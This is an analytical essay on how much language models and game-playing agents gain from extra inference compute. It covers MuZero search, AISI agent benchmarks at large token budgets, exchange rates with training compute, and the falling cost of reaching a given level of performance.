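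Search at play time did not help in Hero, presumably because it seldom found a better move than the policy's own. In Go, the best move often depends on the opponent's exact replies, which are hard to learn in advance for every position, and the opponent here was a program that played at strong amateur level. Acrobot gives a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright, so the policy may not have learned the whole movement. Some of the Acrobot gap may also come from how the agent chose its actions. Without search, it sampled them from the policy's probabilities, while with search, late in training, it nearly always took the action the search ranked highest.

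These gains came with 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number to 625 on the seven tasks other than Go, the median score fell 4.7 points below its usual level. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator prevented the loss, but added only about two points to the usual score. Errors in the learned model therefore can't be the only reason that more search helped so little. On most tasks, the policy was probably already close to the best that search could find with the same value network.

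Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled with the exact simulator. However, the simulator contained information that a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search could make up for missing training. They trained Minipacman agents on between 5 and 100 mazes, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on the fewest mazes. But their scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and had started to fall by 3,125 simulations. Because the simulator was exact, the remaining errors had to come from the policy and the value network.

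### Searching with an inaccurate model

MuZero's policy makes its search better as well as faster. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the guided search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and examines every move at one depth before going deeper. Scores fell sharply, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of breadth-first search try each action once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without any search.

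The value network was trained mainly on positions that the policy leads to, and was less reliable elsewhere. Breadth-first search explored unfamiliar positions and took the maximum of the values it found instead of their average. It therefore over-optimised within a single move, favouring any position that the network rated far too highly.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) looked for the same weakness in the learned model. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. At sampled positions, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

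This limits how much search can improve an agent's play. A much better way of playing usually involves actions the agent rarely takes, and the model predicts the results of those actions badly. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better play, and the models made large errors. A deeper search with such a model would not have found the better play, because the model rated it incorrectly.

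He and colleagues then tested this directly by letting the agents search with and without guidance from the policy. To isolate the learned model, they replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. Unguided search partly worked in the pole task but failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. Guided search improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than with an exact model. In Breakout it never did better than the policy alone.

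The policy therefore kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that guided searches stayed closer to the actions the policy favored and had smaller prediction errors. But guided searches also rarely consider a good move if the policy mistakenly gives it a low probability. A larger search budget can eventually correct this if the model is exact, but with an inaccurate model, the agent may do better to stay close to familiar actions.

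These results leave open why MuZero plays Go at a superhuman level with an imperfect model. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, argue that averaging cancels much of the error. If a move's true value is μ and simulation i makes an error δᵢ, the search's estimate after n simulations is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

Averaging predictions removes most of the error if they are too high about as often as they are too low, but not if they err in the same direction. In 9×9 Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions were much more accurate than single predictions, even though predictions further ahead were less accurate individually. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction, but the errors stayed small.

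Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations in five games. Play kept improving in Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. In Pong the score stayed the same because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman the score fell after thousands of simulations, probably because errors built up in the deeper parts of the tree. A more accurate model could therefore help in Breakout, but not in Pong, where the score is already at the maximum.

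### What carried over to language models

Language models show the same trade-off between training and inference compute, and their gains also level off when a fixed model keeps searching. But explicit tree search, which worked so well for Go, has been much harder to use with them. DeepSeek tried it while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it among the failures. The company split answers into smaller parts, searched over them with guidance from a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. Search improved answers at inference time, but repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model as they had in AlphaZero.

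The first reason DeepSeek gives is that a language model chooses every token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the tree grows far faster than in chess. The second is that it is difficult to train a value model that can judge each step of an unfinished answer. Without accurate values, the search explores the wrong branches, and the model then trains on the results. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) argues that the visit counts AlphaZero uses as training targets may also contain too little information, because a search can try only a tiny share of the possible tokens.

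A search can do without a value model by completing each partial answer several times and counting the correct completions, but this takes a great deal of compute. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a single tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The search also kept backtracking from steps it had already given the highest possible score, probably because of the bonus for neglected moves. By the standard of the value of computation, most of that exploration was wasted. Tree search remains in use with language models, but *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) still finds many cases in which the search continues with no clear sign of improvement.

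DeepSeek got better results by rewarding the model for correct final answers and letting it reason in one long chain. The model learned to try an approach, detect a problem and start again without an explicit search tree. Like AlphaZero, it learned from its own attempts, but its reward came from a check on the final answer instead of the result of a game. Inference-time computation also helps a reasoning model more than it helped MuZero in most Atari games, where the trained policy needed almost no search. A reasoning model relies on its chain of thought for many hard problems because it can't produce the answer in a single step.

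## Which language models gain from more inference compute

Language models vary widely in how much inference compute they can use before they stop improving. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) was an early study of how far inference compute can replace training compute. Its rule of thumb, repeated in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that a technique such as repeated attempts can cut the training compute needed by about a factor of ten if inference compute rises by somewhat more than that. Combining techniques might cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Where answers are easy to check, a million times more inference compute might replace a thousand times more training compute.

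*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain from extra inference compute depends on how hard a problem is for the model. The researchers had one of Google's PaLM 2 models answer each of 500 competition mathematics questions 2,048 times, and sorted the questions into five groups by the model's own success rate. These groups predicted the benefit of extra compute better than human difficulty ratings did. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no search method made meaningful progress.

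### Exchange rates between training and inference

Snell and colleagues also compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They kept the total compute equal, so the comparison depends on how much people use the model. A larger model uses more compute both in training and for every answer. If the models generate 0.08 tokens for each token of training data, the compute saved in training lets the small model use about 258 times as much per answer. If they generate 11 tokens for each training token, the small model can use only about 16 times as much.

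With the first ratio, revising its answers made the small model 21.6% more accurate, in relative terms, than the large one on easy questions. With the second ratio, the small model was 37.2% less accurate than the large one on hard questions.

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in public benchmark results, as part of a fellowship at MIRI. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. Such a limit would achieve little if a model trained below it could use more inference compute to catch up with models trained above it. The data came from Artificial Analysis and covered graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), Humanity's Last Exam and questions about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs into ranges by the number of tokens they used and averaged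 the ten best scores in each range.

For models released in each half-year, using more tokens brought diminishing returns, and scores eventually reached a plateau. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they reached their best scores at higher token counts than older models did. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

These plateaus are weak evidence about any single model, because each curve combines different models. If mediocre models produce the longest runs, the curve will flatten or fall even if the best model would have improved with more tokens. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, which can keep adding correct answers after a single run has stopped improving.

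Training compute had a clearer effect. Models trained with more of it scored higher at any given number of tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% on GPQA Diamond with 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

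The corrected figure still fits the 2023 rule of thumb and is close to the factor of fifteen that Jones measured in Hex. But it comes from one score on one benchmark, and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders. On the questions about long documents, a similar comparison gave a factor of about ten.

The exchange rate may also depend on the kind of training. *How Well Does RL Scale?* finds that OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on software bugs and GPQA Diamond. The essay's analysis predicts this gap if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, which would mean that the tenfold increase saved only a factor of three in inference. OpenAI hasn't published the training figures, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

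Any such rate holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla similarly concludes that extra inference is unlikely to make a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^27.

The cleanest comparison in this data is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens. But on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while helping a customer, the smaller model gained more.

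Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model benefits more on hard benchmarks, while the smaller one can already make progress on easier ones. The general pattern is believable, but the 5.15 ratio between their slopes isn't precise, because each slope is calculated from two scores, one at low effort and one at high effort. For example, if the smaller model had gained 2 points and the larger one 10.3, a one-point error in the smaller model's gain would change the ratio to 3.4 or 10.3.

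### Agents with millions of tokens

Most of those benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one response. In July 2026, AISI published results for agents, which work on a task over many steps, at token budgets far above the usual ones. The main experiment, described in the technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues, compared three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same software and instructions, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback.

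AISI also used earlier data from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and from five models on the simulated network attack, The Last Ones.

These totals include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent normally rereads its history at every step, so a hundred steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens even if the model writes very little. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software had the model replace the older part with a summary.

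The benefit varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase. On the medical questions in HealthBench, raising it to about 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points.

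AISI also estimated how the token budget changes the length of hacking task a model can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The models probably also failed on many long tasks for other reasons, because a budget twenty times as large extended the horizon only about sevenfold. If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure,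 the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold.

The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI noted in an earlier report that its long-horizon estimates relied on only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

Newer models generally gained more from larger budgets. The gap in time horizon between newer and older models was wider at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, and the past year's trend in horizons was about 60% steeper. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later models kept improving for longer. This pattern didn't hold on every task. All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, all six models tested on HealthBench were flat, and a model's age didn't predict whether it had levelled off on SWE-Bench Pro.

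McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks to find the source of these gains. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed this way. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. The improvement therefore came more from solving new tasks, and solving them consistently, than from using fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

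The advantage of newer models reverses when the compute goes into separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
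| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The individual trends are uncertain because there were only six models, and only twelve problems in the FrontierMath set, but they all point in the same direction. The reason may be that newer models can do within a single run what older ones can do only by starting over.

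### Using more compute than in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers a possible reason why newer models can use longer runs. Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks within some range of lengths. Tillman distinguishes models that benefit from extra compute only up to the amounts they used in training from models that keep improving beyond those amounts, an ability called compute extrapolation.

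To measure it, Tillman defines N as the compute per task that covers 99% of training, meaning that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training compute. Taking the single longest task instead would be misleading, because a model is unlikely to learn much from one exceptional case. The ceiling is then the multiple of N at which the model stops improving. The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict. If f(C) is the score that the trend below N predicts for compute C, a model with slope p scores

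f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens up to N = 100,000. With a slope of 0.5 beyond N, it gains half as much, 5 points, from the next tenfold increase. With a slope of zero, it gains nothing. If its ceiling is 20, it stops improving at 20 times N, or 2 million tokens. Tillman expects the slope to decrease far beyond N, and the ceiling to be higher in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can more easily recognise partial progress.

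According to Tillman, there is fairly good evidence that the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lacked this ability, and AI companies began to master it only within the past year. The AISI results fit this timing, since models from the middle of 2025 levelled off on FrontierMath before later ones did. The results don't show that the later models went beyond their training, because the companies haven't published N for any of them.

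The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 itself is also indirect. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that R1 wrote more on harder questions, but nobody controlled how long it worked on each one, so its results didn't show a clear relationship between compute and accuracy. The researchers who built s1, the model trained by imitation that Setlur and colleagues used for comparison, did control the length. When s1 was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and inserted the word "Wait", and accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer. So at least one early reasoning model could benefit from some extra compute when forced to use it, though this would count as compute extrapolation only if the extended chains were longer than those in its training.

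### Larger problems and different tasks

The effect of difficulty is easier to measure on artificial problems whose size a researcher can choose. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model tried 100 examples of every size, from 2 items to 500.

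For each model, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with problem size n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the smallest possible problem, p∞ is the rate on extremely large ones, and ν is the scale of the decline. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size multiplied the length of list it could handle by about 1.6.

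An exponential decline has a large effect on the value of extra attempts. To illustrate, take p₀ as 1 and p∞ as 0, and assume independent attempts and a perfect checker. The fitted values of ν then give these success rates on addition:

| Numbers to add | Smallest model, 1 attempt | Smallest model, 16 attempts | Largest model, 1 attempt | Largest model, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 93% | 87% | nearly 100% |
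| 200 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 25% | 99% |

The small model gains far more than the large one from extra attempts on short lists, but far less on long lists. The two gpt-oss models show the same pattern. The length of the lists in a benchmark therefore affects whether inference compute appears to help weaker or stronger models more.

The number of attempts a smaller model needs to match a larger one changes just as sharply. To match a single attempt by the largest model, the smallest needs about 13 attempts on 50 numbers, about 1,700 on 200 numbers and about 50 million on 500 numbers. A rule such as "ten times the training for fourteen times the inference" can therefore hold only for problems of a particular difficulty. Real small models would probably need even more attempts, because attempts at the same problem often fail in the same way.

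Laber and colleagues found that correct answers got longer as problems grew, but their length depended little on the size of the model. They suggest that a step-by-step method needs a certain number of steps whichever model uses it, and that training rewards correct answers but not short ones. Their results cover one family of older models and four very simple tasks, so the exponents may not apply elsewhere.

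In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested nine models on more realistic tasks. Their eight benchmarks included mathematics, calendar planning and the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. They gave GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, up to 256 separate attempts or 32 rounds of revision, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On 100 easy route problems, its accuracy rose from 42% to 95%, close to that of the reasoning model o1, but it didn't improve significantly on 100 hard ones.

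The same model gained more than 50 points on one set of problems and almost nothing on a harder set of the same type. GPT-4o did better with separate attempts than with revision on competition mathematics, but better with revision on the easy route problems, perhaps because it could find its own mistakes more easily in a short route than in a mathematical argument.

Balachandran and colleagues also compared the weakest model's best answer out of five with the strongest model's average. The gap was only 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but this is weak evidence that a good checker could nearly replace reasoning training there. GPQA questions have four answer options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The gap was much larger on mathematics and route problems, where guessing hardly helps.

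Reasoning training helps some tasks more than others. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the benefit by how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that multiple was four times as high on practice competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI expects that some tasks gained almost nothing.

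### Why the gains differ

Success rates explain much of this. Under the coverage formula, extra attempts add little when a model almost never succeeds or almost always does. As models improve, they start to solve some hard tasks occasionally and some easier ones almost every time. A newer model therefore gains more from extra attempts on tasks that its predecessors could hardly ever solve, and less on tasks that they solved some of the time, as the AISI results show.

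One long run can follow the same rule if the model treats it as a series of attempts. But on most benchmarks, the models stopped producing new answers long before they ran out of tokens. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. At least 92% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their whole budget. A larger budget can't help a model that only repeats its last answer. Separate attempts may still help, because each starts without the earlier mistakes in its context. This probably explains the large gains from ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

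A model also has to recognise when it has found a better answer. In hacking and programming tasks, it can test its work by running it. AISI found the strongest gains in tasks of this kind and suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Results on HealthBench support this. Ten separate runs were much more likely than one to include a good answer, but a longer run added almost nothing, and models that found a good answer often moved away from it. The models could produce better answers but could not reliably identify them.

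The models in the main experiment had the same tools and still differed, so checking doesn't explain everything. Some of the difference probably comes from how well a model uses a long history. An agent that runs for 10 million tokens has to remember which approaches failed, write summaries that keep the important facts, and notice when an early assumption was wrong. If its summaries lose this information, it will repeat old mistakes however large its budget. Tillman expects better management of a model's history to raise the limit on compute extrapolation.

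This part of the explanation has less direct evidence, because none of these studies changed only a model's ability to use long histories. But longer reasoning alone clearly isn't enough. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models logic problems that needed more and more steps. Qwen3.5 wrote more as the problems got deeper, without necessarily getting better at solving them. Kimi-K2.6 wrote most at around 16 steps and less after that. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. In the Microsoft tests, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on recent competition problems, but their accuracy differed by about three points or less.

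### Saturated benchmarks, effort settings and extra training

A flat curve might mean only that a benchmark is saturated, with few solvable problems left. This accounts for some results. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave seven small open models about four times as many tokens. The model that started lowest, at 41.2%, gained 12.4 points, and the one that started highest, at 61.2%, gained nothing. No model finished above 61.2%, so they may all have been approaching the same limit. Saturation could also explain why the newest models in the AISI study gained so little from separate attempts.

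But saturation can't explain why weak models level off at low scores while solvable problems remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones, while newer models completed more of the same attack. GPT-4o made no significant progress on the hard route problems, although other routes existed.

Differences in effort settings are another possible cause. They are a concern in Ruiloba Portilla's pooled data, where one model's run at low effort may appear next to another's at maximum effort, and where higher effort can sometimes make answers worse. They are less of a problem in the main AISI experiment, because all the Anthropic models ran at one setting, all the OpenAI models ran at another, and every model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per response. Comparisons between generations from the same company therefore don't mix low and high effort. However, a setting with the same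 name may produce different behaviour in a newer model, and the shared token limit may restrict some models more than others.

The two gpt-oss models also used the same pair of settings. High effort may have added more tokens for one than for the other, but each slope accounts for this because it is the gain divided by the increase in the logarithm of the token count.

Models that do larger tasks can also easily look as if they benefit more from inference compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, points out that total token use rises when models do tasks that would take a person longer, even if they use no more compute relative to the cost of human labour. This could make recent progress seem to come mainly from spending more on each task. AISI avoided the problem by running old and new models on the same tasks with the same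 budgets, and the newer ones still did better.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that newer models had more training. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* describes how AI companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning and inference compute at the same time. More training could raise a model's success rate on every task, and by the coverage formula this alone would change how much the model gains from search. Training on longer tasks could also teach it specific skills, such as noticing errors and keeping useful notes. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training.

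Two comparisons narrow this down a little. The first is among the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek didn't train directly by reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen-based ones on about 800,000 selected samples from R1. This last stage of training was largely the same across model sizes, but the larger models solved much larger problems, so the strength of the underlying model matters in its own right. The second comparison, s1, shows that a little extra training can affect how a model uses inference compute. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, fine-tuning s1 took only about seven GPU-hours, and its accuracy then rose with the length of its reasoning.

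More training therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how much of its effect comes from higher success rates and how much from skills that matter only in long runs. A company could find out by training copies of one model on tasks of different lengths, matching their success rates on short runs, and then giving them all the same large inference budget. Outside researchers can do this with small open models, but for the strongest models they would need the companies' private records of how much compute each training task used.

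## What extra computation costs, and when a stronger model is the better purchase

A user can often buy dozens of attempts by a weaker model for the price of one attempt by a strong model. The better purchase depends on how often each model solves the problem, how reliably the user can check the results, and how much a correct answer is worth.

### When more compute is worth its price

Suppose a correct answer is worth W dollars. The user should buy another unit of compute if

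(rise in the probability of success) × W > price of the unit

The value of computation can be measured in money. If a bug fix is worth $50 and another dollar of compute would raise the chance of a fix from 60% to 63%, the expected gain is $1.50, so the dollar is worth spending. If it would raise the chance only to 61%, the expected gain is 50 cents, which is less than the compute costs. A larger purchase may still be worthwhile, because ten dollars of compute may achieve something that one dollar can't.

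The rule has a simple solution when success grows with the logarithm of spending, as it does on many benchmarks. If every tenfold increase in spending raises the probability of success by s, then a user who has already spent x dollars gains s/(x ln 10) from the next one. The gain equals the price when

x = sW / ln 10

If the slope is 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, the user should therefore spend about 4.3% of what a success is worth, or $4.30 on a $100 task and $430 on a $10,000 task. That hundredfold increase raises the chance of success by 20 points. This holds only while the curve keeps its slope. Once a model reaches its plateau, more of the same compute is wasted, however valuable the task.

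### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

Imagine a strong model that solves a problem 60% of the time and costs $1 per attempt. A weak model costs $0.02 per attempt. If a perfect checker is available at no charge, the weak model matches the strong one after k attempts, where 1 − (1 − p)^k first reaches 60%:

| Weak model's success rate | Attempts needed | Price of all attempts | Average price if the user stops at the first success |
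|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | $0.36 | $0.24 |
| 2% | 46 | $0.92 | $0.61 |
| 1% | 92 | $1.84 | $1.21 |
| 0.5% | 183 | $3.66 | $2.40 |

At a 5% success rate, the weak model costs about a third as much as the strong model. At 0.5%, it costs more than three times as much. The two cost the same at about 1.8% if the user buys all the attempts at once, and at 1.2% if the user can stop at the first success. In the latter case, each model costs an average of $1.67 per correct answer.

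The price difference between two models is public, but the difference in their success rates depends on the problem. In Laber and colleagues' addition tests, for example, the smallest model needed about 13 attempts to match the largest on short lists but about 1,700 on longer ones. If each attempt cost a fiftieth as much, the smallest model would be cheaper to use than the largest on the short lists but more expensive on the longer ones.

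An average success rate can also mislead the buyer. If the weak model's 5% comes from a few easy problems, extra attempts won't help it match the strong model on the rest.

Checking also costs money. With 18 attempts to check instead of one, the weak model loses its price advantage once each check costs about 4 cents. An automatic test may cost less, but a programmer who spends a minute reading each patch costs far more.

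### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. For the weak model that succeeds 5% of the time, the first accepted answer is correct only 51% of the time. However many attempts it makes, this model can't match the strong model's 60% unless the checker accepts fewer than 3.5% of wrong answers. For the model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the checker would have to accept fewer than about one wrong answer in 300.

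With a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, the better of these weak models does reach 60%, after 21 attempts costing $0.42. But it also returns a wrong answer about 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a single attempt by the strong model. If a wrong answer does H dollars of harm, an attempt is worth buying only when

ptW > (1 − p)fH + c

where c is the price of the attempt, and t and f are the probabilities that the checker accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. Take f = 5%, and let a correct answer be worth $10 and a wrong one do $10 of harm. An attempt by the weak model then brings 50 cents in expected benefit and 47.5 cents in expected harm. After the 2-cent price, half a cent is left. The strong model's attempt has an expected net value of $4.80. Cheap attempts are therefore a good purchase mainly where checking is both cheap and very accurate.

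### Rising costs behind a straight line

AI companies often present the benefits of inference compute as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord points out that such a line looks like steady progress but means that costs rise exponentially. Suppose a hundredfold increase in spending raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 80%, roughly what OpenAI's chart for its o1 model showed on competition mathematics. Each ten-point gain then multiplies the cost by 2.15. If 20% accuracy costs $1 per problem, 30% costs $2.15, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100, so the first ten-point gain adds $1.15 and the last adds $54.

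Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. The most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do one for about $3. OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, so the results didn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from the larger budget.

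Simply repeating attempts also produces exponential costs, so a straight line is little evidence that a model reasons well. Ord suggests looking for a higher plateau or a steeper line, like the one alpha-beta search produces in chess. Ord is less impressed when the line moves left, so that every score costs, say, a third as much. But that shift can matter a great deal to a buyer, especially if it happens every year.

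### Does the buyer keep paying for better reasoning?

Ord has also argued that the gains from reinforcement learning raise the cost of every answer. A company pays for training only once, so the training cost per answer falls as the model gives more answers. If training costs $100 million and the model gives 10 billion answers, it adds one cent to each. But Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If a model has to write three times as much to achieve the improvement, every answer costs about three times as much to produce, however many users there are.

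Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning has poor returns. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in this training raised the score from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Matching the full gain from inference, from 20% to 80%, would therefore take 10,000 times as much training.

The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It accepted that many harder tasks require more steps, which users have to pay for, and that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, buying that compute is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But it argued that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls, because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and software and chips improve.

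OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of five in a year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

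The reply also calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and Ord's slopes come from few data points. Better training methods can change the slope. In one experiment, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the experiment used much less compute than OpenAI did.

The factor of 10,000 is therefore very uncertain, but Ord's point about paying at every use still holds for anyone who always wants the best model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. A user who repeats the same task therefore pays less each year, while one who keeps moving to harder tasks may pay more.

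### How fast the price of an ability falls

Epoch AI's fuller study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026), measured costs on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year.

虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, explains the method. Epoch AI combined many models' curves of score against cost, took the lowest cost at which any model reached a given score, and tracked how this minimum fell as new models came out. The method includes the number of tokens as well as their price, which matters because a model whose tokens cost a tenth as much saves nothing if it needs ten times as many. An earlier Epoch AI estimate used prices per token and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

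An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction. This was much faster than the average decline. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles. The decline isn't always smooth. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little until a sharp drop in mid-2026.

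Costs fall fastest for new abilities, by 66% per quarter at first and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Suppose the $1 strong model's ability is new and the $0.02 weak model's is two years old. After one quarter at these rates, one strong attempt costs 34 cents and 18 weak attempts cost 24 cents. After two quarters, the strong attempt costs 12 cents and the weak ones cost 17 cents. A user who built a system around many weak attempts could find within six months that one strong attempt costs less.

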